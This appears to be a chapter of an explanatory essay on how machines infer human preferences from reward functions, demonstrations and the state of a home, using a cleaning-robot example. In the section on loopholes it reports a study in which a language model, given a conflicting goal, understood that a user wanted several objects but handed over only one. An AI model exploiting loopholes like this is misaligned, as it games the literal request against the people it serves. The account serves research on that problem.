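Engineers often instruct a machine with a reward function instead of a sentence. The function scores the machine's behavior, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret it much as a pragmatic listener interprets a sentence. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on the lawns and paths she has in mind. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never mentioned. If it takes her function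 as the definition of what she wants, it has no reason to avoid the lava and drives in.

*Inverse reward design* treats the function as evidence about what she wants. It works as follows.

1. Alice has a true reward function, with weights w* on features such as time taken and type of ground. She may not be able to write it down.
2. She pictures a training environment M and writes a proxy w′ that should make the robot behave well there.
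3. She is therefore more likely to write a proxy the better its results in M are by her true standard:

P(w′ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × expected true value, under w*, of what a robot following w′ does in M)

4. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the robot's belief about her true weights:

P(w* | w′, M) ∝ P(w′ | w*, M) × P(w*)

Including the training environment in both formulas protects the robot. If that environment has no lava, a function that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it produce the same path. Alice's proxy is then equally probable under both, so it doesn't change the robot's belief about lava, and the robot remains uncertain.

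The same formula shows how one score can mean different things in different apartments. Suppose the owner can score the cleaner on visible dirt or on all dirt, and chooses visible dirt. The cleaner then gets the best score it can in the least time.

- If they wrote the score for an unfurnished studio, there was nowhere to hide dirt, and either score would have produced the same thorough clean. The likelihood ratio is 1, and belief in the thorough hypothesis stays at 50%.
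- If they wrote it for a furnished apartment, the visible-dirt score would have produced a cover-up, with a net value of 1 or 9, and the other score a thorough clean, worth 7 either way. The probability of picking the visible-dirt score is about 0.25% under the thorough hypothesis and 88% under the presentable one. Belief in the thorough hypothesis drops to 0.3%.

This is hard to calculate for a realistic problem. To judge how much Alice's choice reveals about what she wants, the robot has to work out how well every other function she could have written would have worked, which means making a separate plan for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the answer, either by sampling some of the alternatives or by treating Alice as if she had demonstrated the behaviour her function produces. In the second method, the more reliable a designer the robot assumes Alice is, the more demonstrations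 it assumes she gave.

The researchers had the robot choose the path that did best under the worst plausible reward function, because planning for the average of the plausible functions would ignore its uncertainty. They trained it on maps of dirt and grass, then tested it on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it could tell terrain types apart, and usually avoided it even when it saw only 50 raw sensor numbers with no marker for lava. It struggled when the ground was first labelled by a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

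In another version, one sensor's readings for lava matched the target, while the other's matched grass. The two sensors had always given consistent readings in training, so Alice's function could have relied on either. The robot went to the target that matched on both sensors. Similarly, a cleaner unsure whether "clean" means no visible dirt or no dirt at all would choose a result that meets both definitions.

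These tests used simulated designers, and the method again treats mistakes as random noise, although a real designer may make the same mistake every time, such as forgetting closets. The robot must also know which situations the designer had in mind, and, as before, its list of hypotheses must include one close to the truth. A robot that plans for the worst case by avoiding everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

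*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on the idea that an objective is evidence about one setting. Designers write a separate reward function for each environment, and the robot combines them as independent observations. The researchers found that this was less work for the designers and led to better results. In the apartment example, the owner could describe a good living room and a good closet separately.

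### What the home already shows

The state of a home may show what its owner wants but forgot to mention. Shah and colleagues based their method on the idea that people have already been arranging their home to suit themselves before the robot arrives. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands in the way. She doesn't tell the robot to avoid the vase, but she has been walking around the room for some time without breaking it, which would be surprising if she didn't care about it.

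The method asks how probable the present state of the room is under each possible reward function. Nobody recorded the past, so the robot adds up all the pasts that could have led here:

P(state now | reward function) = sum, over every past ending in that state, of P(that past | reward function)

Suppose Alice crosses the room once a day, and cutting straight through would gain her 1 point by saving time but break the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, the Boltzmann model gives her a 73% chance of cutting through each day, so the vase would survive one day with probability 0.27 and five days with probability 0.0014. If breaking it would lose her 10 points, it would almost certainly survive all five. An intact vase after five days is therefore about 700 times more likely if she cares about it than if she doesn't. If the vase stands in a corner where Alice never walks, it survives whether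 or not she cares about it, so the robot learns nothing from seeing it intact.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated worlds. It failed in the one with the vase in the corner, where the robot's route went past the vase and the robot broke it. It did well in the others, including one where a simpler rule against changing anything would have failed. In that world, a toy train needed a fresh battery to keep running. One battery was already gone and the train was working, so the robot concluded that Alice was happy to use up batteries, and put in another. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it spared the vase in the corner, because Alice had walked through that corner in some of the pasts it then considered.

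The robot's conclusions also depend on how long it assumes Alice has been active. If it overestimates that time, it will treat an intact vase as even stronger evidence that she wants it intact. But it will also conclude from two apples in a basket that she hardly cares about picking apples, when two apples picked in a few minutes would suggest that she likes it. The method is therefore safer for learning what not to do than for finding new tasks.

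All this took place in tiny grids whose workings the robot knew completely. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced that knowledge with learned models that let the robot simulate a person's actions backwards in time. Their algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in simulated robot bodies from a single snapshot of a skilled performance, though these simulations, like the grids, are far simpler than a home.

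In the apartment, the cleaner could look behind the stove before starting. Dust gathers there unless somebody removes it, so a clean floor is strong evidence that the owner cares about hidden dirt, though a previous cleaner may have cleaned it unasked. Jeon and colleagues give a similar example of a carpet with no footprints, which suggests that people have been walking around it. A dirty floor behind the stove is much weaker evidence that the owner doesn't care about hidden dirt. An owner who only cares about appearances would never clean there, but one who cares about hidden dirt too may have fallen behind, which would explain why they are asking for help.

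In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) give the example of Alice, who asks for her messy room to be cleaned. The mess gives their method no reason to infer that she wants it clean. Their algorithm added the inferred reward to the requested one, with an adjustable weight between them, but they say it would be better to notice the conflict and ask her.

### Preferences that common sense can't supply

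General knowledge can fill only the gaps that most people would fill the same way. "Clean the kitchen" also leaves open where things belong, what needs washing by hand and what to do first, and households differ on all of these. Xu and colleagues built a test from 290 such preferences in simulated homes and other buildings. They gave an AI model three past episodes of a person's behaviour, then a vague request in a new setting, and the model had to name the preference that applied.

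| Preferences named correctly by GPT-5.5 | With past episodes | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to handle and store things | 92% | 82% |
| What order to do things in | 78% | 19% |
| Overall | 85% | 50% |

A model can use common sense to guess where most things are stored, since nearly everyone keeps milk in the fridge, but common sense is little help in predicting whether this person wipes the shelves before or after putting the shopping away. GPT-5.5 read the episodes as exact written logs, while Gemini-3.1-Pro had to work from video. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 58% with the episodes and 23% without them.

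Carrying out the preference was easier than discovering it, at least for storage and handling. The researchers counted how many steps they would have to add, remove or change to correct a model's plan. When they told GPT-5.5 the preference, its plans needed an average of 0.14 changes in tasks of about 16 steps. When it had to infer the preference and state it before planning, its plans needed 2.4 changes, and when it planned directly from the episodes, they needed 6.1. Every language model in the test met the literal request more than 95% of the time, so checking only for literal compliance would have missed nearly all of these differences. The researchers wrote the preferences themselves and gave the models the relevant episodes. A real household assistant would have to find those episodes among months of others, so it may do worse than the models did here.

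### Understanding a request and dodging it

A listener can understand exactly what the speaker meant and still do something else. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, describe a mother who tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back, then returns to find all the toys in a heap on the bed. The daughter did something very similar to the cover-up, even though she understood the request.

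Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children. The parents reported that 60% of the children exploited loopholes like this or had in the past. The behavior typically began at five or six, peaked at seven or eight, and tapered off from nine or ten. Parents can't always tell a loophole from honest confusion, but 93% of them correctly identified one in a test story.

Children seem to use loopholes because doing so gets them into less trouble than refusing. One child in the parents' stories, told to hold hands when crossing the road, held their own hands together. In a second study, 55 adults read stories in which a child obeyed, refused or found a loophole, and rated how much trouble the child would be in on a scale from 0 to 3. They rated loopholes about 0.65 points lower than refusal, and funnier. In *Learning Loopholes*, a later set of four studies with 733 participants,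 children also expected less trouble for a loophole than for disobedience, and predicted that other children would use loopholes more often when their goals conflicted with the parent's. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’* reports that the youngest children tested, who were four, expected the same trouble either way, and that by age eight children could reliably invent loopholes when asked.

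Adults do the same when refusing is too risky. *Loopholes*, a related paper, describes a Cossack cavalry unit whose officers ordered it to block marching workers during the Russian revolution of 1917. The riders lined up their horses and kept still while the marchers ducked under them. In the paper's studies, people mostly exploited loopholes with equals or superiors, and expected others to do so most when goals conflicted and refusing would have bad consequences.

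So exploiting a loophole takes an ambiguous request, a listener who understands what was meant, and a reason to prefer the other reading. A cleaner who wants only what the owner wants has no such reason, but one paid per apartment does, and a machine rewarded for visible tidiness might too.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave language models a reason of this kind. They told each model to keep as many of its objects, such as gold rings, as it could, but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked it separately what the user wanted, it answered "more than one" every time. It gave up cheap objects no more readily than expensive ones, whereas a person would probably give up a paper clip more readily than a sports car.

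Other models in the same test usually handed over several objects, and all the models tested are now old. The researchers also supplied the conflicting goal, so the result shows that a model can exploit a loophole, but not that it would do so unprompted. Still, the result means that a system's ability to explain what a person meant is poor evidence that it will act accordingly.

Some developers address this by writing down how a model should treat requests. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*, Claude now considers both the "immediate desires and final goals" of the people it helps. The immediate desire of someone moving out might be a clean apartment by Friday, and the final goal might be to get a deposit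 back. Hiding the mess in the closet would put the deposit at risk, since the landlord might look there. For someone whose parents are coming, hiding it might serve both the desire and the goal. Under this rule, the model still has to infer the final goal. People also wrote the rule with certain situations in mind, so in an unfamiliar one the model faces the same problem as Alice's robot at the edge of the lava.

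## Learning from demonstrations

An owner who can't put their standard of cleanliness into words may still be able to show it by cleaning the apartment while the cleaner watches. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would lead a person to behave as the owner did. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common version of the algorithm, which repeats four steps. In the apartment, they might go like this:

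1. Propose a reward function. The algorithm might start with 10 points for removing visible dirt and nothing for removing hidden dirt, minus the usual penalty for time. This is the presentable hypothesis.
2. Predict how a person with that reward function would behave. They would remove the visible dirt 99% of the time and the hidden dirt 27% of the time.
3. Compare the prediction with the demonstrations. If the owner removed both kinds of dirt every time, the prediction is nearly right for visible dirt and far too low for hidden dirt.
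4. Update the reward function to shrink the mismatch. Raising the points for hidden dirt from 0 to 4 brings the prediction up from 27% to 73%. Then go back to step 2.

These figures use β = 0.5 instead of 1, because an evening of cleaning gives a person more chances to make mistakes than a single choice between two finished results. The loop ends when the predictions match the demonstrations closely enough. A Bayesian version keeps a probability for every candidate reward function instead of improving a single guess.

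Step 2 usually takes the most computation, since the algorithm must work out a good plan for each reward function it proposes. The method can still work on a large scale. The biggest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The route recommendations based on it improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

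### Copying the behaviour instead

A simpler approach, imitation learning, records what the person does in each situation and trains the machine to do the same. It needs no reward function and doesn't assume the person is good at the job. Copying may be enough for a cleaning robot that will only work in one apartment, with the same furniture and the same kinds of mess.

Copying a demonstration becomes risky when the setting changes. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) describes a cook who moves a box of crackers into the storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. The cook may have wanted the crackers put away, or the box may have been blocking the bowl. A robot that copies every action will move the box even in a kitchen where the box blocks nothing.

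A reward function is meant to carry over to new situations, but some learned scores don't. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. One method, GAIL, learned a score for how closely the ant's movements resembled the demonstrations. When researchers disabled two of the ant's legs, GAIL failed completely because its score depended on how the undamaged body moved. Another method, AIRL, was designed to separate the goal from the effects of the ant's original body. With AIRL, the damaged ant developed a new crawling gait.

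### What one demonstration is worth

Suppose the cleaner watches the owner do a thorough clean and can see the whole apartment, including under the sofa. The net values are the same as before, and the owner could have done a thorough clean, done a cover-up or done nothing. With β = 0.5, the Boltzmann model gives a thorough clean these probabilities:

- If the owner wants a thorough job: e^3.5 / (e^3.5 + e^0.5 + e^0) = 33.1 / 35.8, or 0.93.
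- If the owner wants a presentable apartment: e^3.5 / (e^3.5 + e^4.5 + e^0) = 33.1 / 124.1, or 0.27.

The likelihood ratio is about 3.5, so belief in the thorough hypothesis rises from 50% to 78%. A second demonstration of the same kind raises it to 92%. The first leaves much doubt because a person who only wants a presentable apartment would still do a thorough clean about a quarter of the time. If β were 1, the ratio would be about 8.4.

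| What the owner does | Probability if thorough | Probability if presentable | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough clean | 92.6% | 26.7% | 3.5 |
| Cover-up | 4.6% | 72.5% | 0.06 |
| Nothing | 2.8% | 0.8% | 3.5 |

Now suppose the cleaner learns from a camera that shows only the visible surfaces. A thorough clean and a cover-up look the same, so the cleaner has to add their probabilities. Their sum, the probability of a tidy-looking room, is 0.972 under the thorough hypothesis and 0.992 under the presentable one. The ratio is 0.98, so belief in the thorough hypothesis falls from 50% to 49.5%.

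That small change comes entirely from the fact that, with these invented numbers, someone who wants a thorough job is slightly more likely to skip cleaning altogether. A hundred tidy-looking evenings in a row would reduce belief in the thorough hypothesis to about 12%, but only because the owner never skipped one. The cleaner would be wrong to treat this drop as evidence of what the owner wants done under the sofa.

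A better camera would help here, and so might a better guess about what happened out of view. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) presents a method for learning when the view is partly blocked and the robot's perception is unreliable. In tests on a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a person, it was more accurate and faster than an earlier method. A learner can fill such gaps when the hidden part of the job affects something it can see. If an onion disappears behind the person's arm and reappears in a bin, the learner can infer that the person put it there, but a video of a tabletop gives it no evidence about crumbs under the sofa.

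If there had been no hidden dirt, a camera would not have helped. The owner could only have cleaned the visible surfaces or left them, and each result would have the same value under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio would be exactly 1, as it was for the fork when the plate never moved, so the cleaner would learn nothing from more evenings like this.

### Reward functions that fit equally well

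Suppose the cleaner could watch one owner in one apartment forever, see everything, and know exactly how reliable the owner is. It would eventually learn the owner's policy π, meaning the probability of each action in each situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions would fit that policy. In the notation used here, their answer is

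r(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × E[v(next situation) | s, a]

Here s is a situation, a is an action, and E is the average over the situations the action might lead to. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The function v gives the total future reward the person can expect from each situation, including a bonus for varying their actions. Whatever function we choose for v, the formula gives a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly.

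Behaviour alone can't determine the rewards because there are more unknowns than independent observations. With n situations and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, one too few for each situation. Rawat and Rust point out that setting v to zero gives a reward function equal to the logarithm of the person's action probabilities, which fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates what the person did.

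Any two reward functions that fit the same policy therefore differ only by what researchers call potential-based shaping:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(next situation) | s, a]

The potential Φ (phi) gives each situation a number. An action's reward increases by the number for the situation it leaves and decreases by the discounted number for the one it leads to. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002 for models of choice over time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general sets of situations and actions, including continuous ones. The reward function is *identifiable* from behaviour in one environment only up to shaping, and the shaping terms are the remaining *ambiguity*.

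Suppose the owner can push the sofa aside and sweep the floor underneath. Pushing gives a reward of −1 for the effort, sweeping gives a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be −10 when the dirty floor is exposed and 0 otherwise.

| Action | Owner's reward | Shaping | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push the sofa aside | −1 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 8 |
| Sweep the exposed floor and finish | 10 | −10 | 0 |
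| Leave the exposed floor dirty | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Leave without touching the sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learned reward function gives each plan the same total value as the owner's rewards do, although it looks wrong because it gives points for pushing furniture and none for sweeping. Pushing the sofa and then sweeping is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 to the owner and 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8 under the learned rewards. Under both sets of rewards, pushing the sofa and then leaving is worth −1, and leaving at once is worth 0. So the owner's behavior in this apartment can't show which set is right.

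Now the robot moves to a home where the sofa is too heavy to shift. The owner would give up, since each push loses a point and achieves nothing. The robot has learned that pushing is worth 8, so it keeps pushing indefinitely. Its reward function relies on the assumption that a push exposes the floor, which was true only in the first home.

### When the differences matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general test. Ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same result in the intended use. If the robot stays in the first apartment and plans well, it will sweep the floor under either set of rewards.

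The differences can also be harmless in a new home if the learner bases the shaping on what happens rather than on the action. In the heavy-sofa home, a push that moves nothing would earn no shaping, and the robot would count it as −1, just as the owner does. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. But the learner observes only behaviour, which doesn't reveal which part of its reward function is shaping.

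AIRL, the method behind the crawling ant, is designed to learn the two parts separately. Kang shows that it is guaranteed to find the true reward only under strict conditions. For example, the reward must depend on the situation alone and not on the action, and each action must have a predictable result. If any condition fails, the ambiguity returns. The conditions are unlikely to all hold in a home, because people prefer actions that take less effort and a sofa doesn't always move when pushed.

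Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in each situation. In the sofa example, we could set the reward for leaving to 0 everywhere. This rules out the learned rewards in the table because they give −10 for leaving an exposed floor dirty. Kang calls the assumption a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because a wrong value can lead to wrong predictions in a new environment. Both points are correct. If an owner hates leaving exposed dirt, their true reward for it might be −10, but a reward of 0 would fit their behaviour in the first apartment just as well.

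Another option is to prefer simple reward functions. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. Their algorithms look for rewards that change as rarely as possible over time, or that depend on as few features as possible. This is sensible when people's goals are that simple, but otherwise it is a tie-breaking rule like Ng and Russell's.

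### Watching the same person in different places

More varied demonstrations can narrow the set without such assumptions. If the cleaner sees the owner leave the sofa alone in the home where it is heavy, that is strong evidence against the learned rewards in the table, under which the owner would keep pushing.

Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour in two environments can be enough to identify the reward function. The same reward function has to fit their formula in both environments, with a separate v for each. This gives one equation for each combination of situation and action, and two unknown values of v for each situation. If the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, the equations determine the reward function up to a constant, which doesn't affect any choice in their model. Two different discount factors can also be enough, for example when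 the same person cleans once in a hurry and once with time to spare. Unless the environments differ substantially, small errors in the estimated behaviour can become large errors in the reward function.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what a researcher can learn by changing the environment. In one example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square called x, and the path sometimes crosses another square, y. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like y and cross it when doing so doesn't make the path longer. Moving the walls shows that it does like y. Another arrangement shows how much, because the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

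They then asked how quickly someone could learn the rewards if they could redesign the grid at will. The method has two stages:

1. Give the agent a choice between pairs of squares, and keep the winners until only the best square remains. Find the worst square in the same way.
2. For every other square, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best square or the worst. Adjust the odds until the two options are about equally attractive. Those odds give the square's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

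One experiment can test many squares at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares. The experiments still don't determine the units or the zero point. Amin and Singh assume an agent that always picks the best option, so its choices show which option is better but not by how many points. A Boltzmann-rational person picks the worse option more often when the gap is small, so a learner who knows β can infer the size of the gap from how often that happens.

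Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can redesign a home at will, so they also tested a case where the researcher could only build walls. On grids of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even with the best single maze they tried, the largest error in the estimated rewards averaged more than 5. They found that adding mazes chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible was an effective way to identify the rewards.

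The variety of demonstrations can matter more than their number. Suppose that in a furnished apartment, the owner drags out the sofa and sweeps behind it. They may want the hidden floor clean, or they may enjoy rearranging furniture and sweep whatever floor this uncovers. We can give this *rearranging hypothesis* the same values as the thorough hypothesis in the furnished apartment, so no demonstration there can distinguish the two.

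Now the owner empties the apartment and cleans it again. There is nowhere to hide dirt, so they can only clean or do nothing. Under the thorough and presentable hypotheses, cleaning still has a net value of 7 and a probability of 97%. Under the rearranging hypothesis, the owner has no furniture to enjoy moving. If a clean floor is worth 2 points to them and the time spent cleaning subtracts 3, the probability of cleaning is only 38%.

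| Likelihood ratio from one thorough clean | Furnished apartment | Emptied apartment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough against presentable | 3.5 | 1 |
| Thorough against rearranging | 1 | 2.6 |

Suppose the cleaner starts by considering the three hypotheses equally likely. After six thorough cleans in the furnished apartment, the thorough and rearranging hypotheses are tied at almost 50% each. If there are instead three thorough cleans in each apartment, the thorough hypothesis reaches 92%.

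How varied the demonstrations need to be depends on where the learner will use what it learns. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which one demonstrator's behaviour is enough to learn a reward function that still works after small changes in how the environment responds to actions. For arbitrary changes, its guarantee requires at least two demonstrators who share a reward function and act in sufficiently different environments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lets the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration.

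### Adding an instruction to the demonstration

People often say something while they demonstrate, and even a vague remark can rule out many explanations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who guides a robot arm carrying a mug along a curved path and says "stay away". The path might mean that the robot should avoid a laptop, keep near the person, or move in curves, and the remark doesn't specify what to stay away from. Together, they suggest staying away from the laptop.

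*Masked IRL* combines the two in three steps:

1. As in *GIFT*, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path, but here it rewrites the instruction to explain the difference. If several explanations fit, it can return more than one.
2. A language model reads the clarified instruction and marks which parts of the scene matter. The robot describes the scene with 19 numbers, such as the positions of its gripper, the laptop and the person. For "stay away from the laptop", only the positions of the gripper and the laptop should count. This list of relevant and irrelevant numbers is the *mask*.
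3. The robot trains a reward function to fit the demonstrations. During training, it randomly changes the numbers marked irrelevant and adds a penalty whenever the reward changes as a result.

The penalty addresses a common problem with small sets of demonstrations. If the person happened to stand on the left every time, a reward function could fit the data by favouring people who stand on the left. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but one mistake in the mask would then remove information the robot needs. With a penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh such a mistake.

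The researchers first tested the method in simulation, with a robot arm delivering a mug. The simulated people could want the mug near to or far from the table, the laptop, the person or the person's face, or might not care. They could also have a preference about its tilt, which made 242 possible combinations. The researchers measured how often the learned reward function picked the better of two new paths. *Masked IRL* did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. Compared with *Masked IRL*, an earlier method that used the instruction without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach a comparable score, and a method that deleted the irrelevant numbers needed up to 33% more.

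A second experiment used instructions with a part missing, such as "stay close" or just "table". The language model's clarifications included the right one 76.4% of the time. Without clarification, 53% of the numbers it marked as relevant were relevant. With clarification, 71% were, although the share of relevant numbers it found fell slightly, from 91% to 88%. With clarified instructions, *Masked IRL* picked the better path 21.4% more often than the earlier method did with the vague ones. That comparison is somewhat generous to *Masked IRL*, because the researchers ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate run, which a robot in someone's home wouldn't be able to identify.

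The method also worked on a real robot arm. Two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers measured how far the path chosen using each learned reward function fell short of the best available path. With masks from the language model, the shortfall was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method, and with perfect masks it was 59.4% smaller. According to MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, the team plans to add cameras so the robot can pick out the relevant objects around it.

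All these tests involved short tasks where a few known features covered everything the person might want. "Clean the apartment" would be harder, because the mask might rule out something the owner cares about before the robot has learned what matters. If the language model marks the dirt under the sofa as irrelevant, the penalty discourages the robot from taking it into account, even when the owner moves the sofa every time. Comparing the demonstration with a quicker way of doing the job offers some protection. The quickest way to make a room look clean leaves the sofa where it is, so the clarified instruction should account for the owner moving it. Hwang and colleagues suggest that future versions also track how uncertain each mask is.

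## Separating what a person wants from their mistakes and their means

An owner cleans the apartment on five evenings while the cleaner watches, and never sweeps under the bed. The owner may not mind the dust there. Or they may want it gone but keep forgetting to sweep there, believe the floor there is already clean, or be saving the time for something else.

In the apartment table, removing hidden dirt adds 8 points for someone who wants a thorough job, and the extra time subtracts 2. Suppose the same numbers apply to sweeping under the bed, which the person either does or skips each evening, and that β is 0.5, as for the other demonstrations.

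| Story about the owner | Worth of a clean floor there | How sweeping looks to the owner, net | Chance of skipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't mind the dust | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 73% |
| Believes the floor is clean | 8 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 73% |
| Has a use for the time worth another 8 | 8 | 8 − 2 − 8 = −2 | 73% |
| Forgets on 72% of evenings | 8 | 8 − 2 = 6, when they remember | 73% |

All four stories give five skipped evenings a probability of about 21%, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1. In three of them the owner values a clean floor under the bed, but a learner with the standard model leaves out those three. It compares an owner who doesn't mind the dust with an alert, well-informed one who does and would skip the bed on only about 5% of evenings. After five skipped evenings, it puts the odds at about 870,000 to 1 in favor of the owner not minding.

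### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The cleaner could rule out some of these explanations by pointing at the dust and seeing what the owner does. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) showed that other explanations will always fit what the owner does. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

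Their first result, which has a one-line proof, is that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For any behaviour, one possible planner produces it whatever reward function the planner receives, so every reward function is consistent with that behaviour.

To see what this allows, suppose the owner always sweeps the living room and always skips the bed. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What a competent robot would do with that reward function |
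| --- | --- | --- |
| Pursues its reward but forgets the bed | Points for each clean floor | Sweep both |
| Always takes the best immediate action | 1 for doing what the owner does, 0 for anything else | Sweep the living room, skip the bed |
| Always takes the worst immediate action | −1 for doing what the owner does, 0 for anything else | Skip the living room, sweep under the bed |
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
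| The first planner, but pursuing the reverse of its reward | Minus points for each clean floor | Leave both dirty |

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the learner already knows everything the person would do, so more watching can't help. Changing the home doesn't help either. Demonstrations in varied homes can remove much of the ambiguity that comes from shaping, but only if the learner knows how the person plans. When it doesn't, every row of the table still reproduces the person's behaviour in each new home. Whatever the robot does, some reward function remains under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible robot could lose.

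A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward function, and argued that this fails too:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour. Any pair that fits must therefore contain enough information to describe the behaviour, and can't be much shorter than the shortest description of it.
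2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into the second, third or fourth row of the table. Those rows are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. The last row differs from the first only by two reversals of sign, so it is about equally simple. Simplicity can't tell a goal from its opposite.
4. A realistic version of the first row is longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those buyers needs a number for each.

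The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the right answer is one character long, but they would need to know the answer first. The fourth step is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what counts as irrational and that one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the third step is still a problem, because a robot that picked the last row would spread dirt.

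### Why predicting a person is not enough

Christiano reached a similar conclusion from a practical direction, with his *easy goal inference problem*. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. It is "easy" because it removes the usual obstacles of scarce data and slow computers, but he thought it was still wide open.

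The table would correctly predict that the owner will skip the bed. A robot that acted on this prediction would skip it too, and so clean no better than the owner. To do better, the robot needs a model of the owner's errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair", so that it can tell which behaviour to keep and which to discard. More accurate prediction won't supply this model, because even a perfect prediction includes the mistakes.

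He also doubted that a deeper theory of the brain would settle the question. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not what a person wants when they ask for a clean apartment.

### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

People often guess each other's goals and agree about who is making a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, which don't come from observation alone. One might be that a person who remembers the dust and knows it is there usually acts on what they want. That would eliminate the third and fifth rows of the table. Their argument means that somebody has to supply an assumption about how people go wrong, but it is no reason to give up on learning goals from behaviour.

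Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the vase experiments, described an attempt to do this to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Shah and three colleagues had a neural network learn the planner from simulated people with biases. One bias makes someone prefer two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30, but take the single chocolate when day 30 comes. When the researchers trained the planner and the reward function together, with no further assumptions, the two reproduced the simulated people's behaviour. But pursuing the learned reward function earned about zero true reward on average, as pursuing a random one would have.

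They then tried two remedies, both of which assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks:

- The learner gets some tasks where it knows the goal. It learns the person's planner from those, freezes it, and uses it to infer the goals of the remaining tasks.
- The learner knows no goals but assumes that the person is nearly optimal. It first trains the planner to make perfect choices, then adjusts it to fit what the person actually does.

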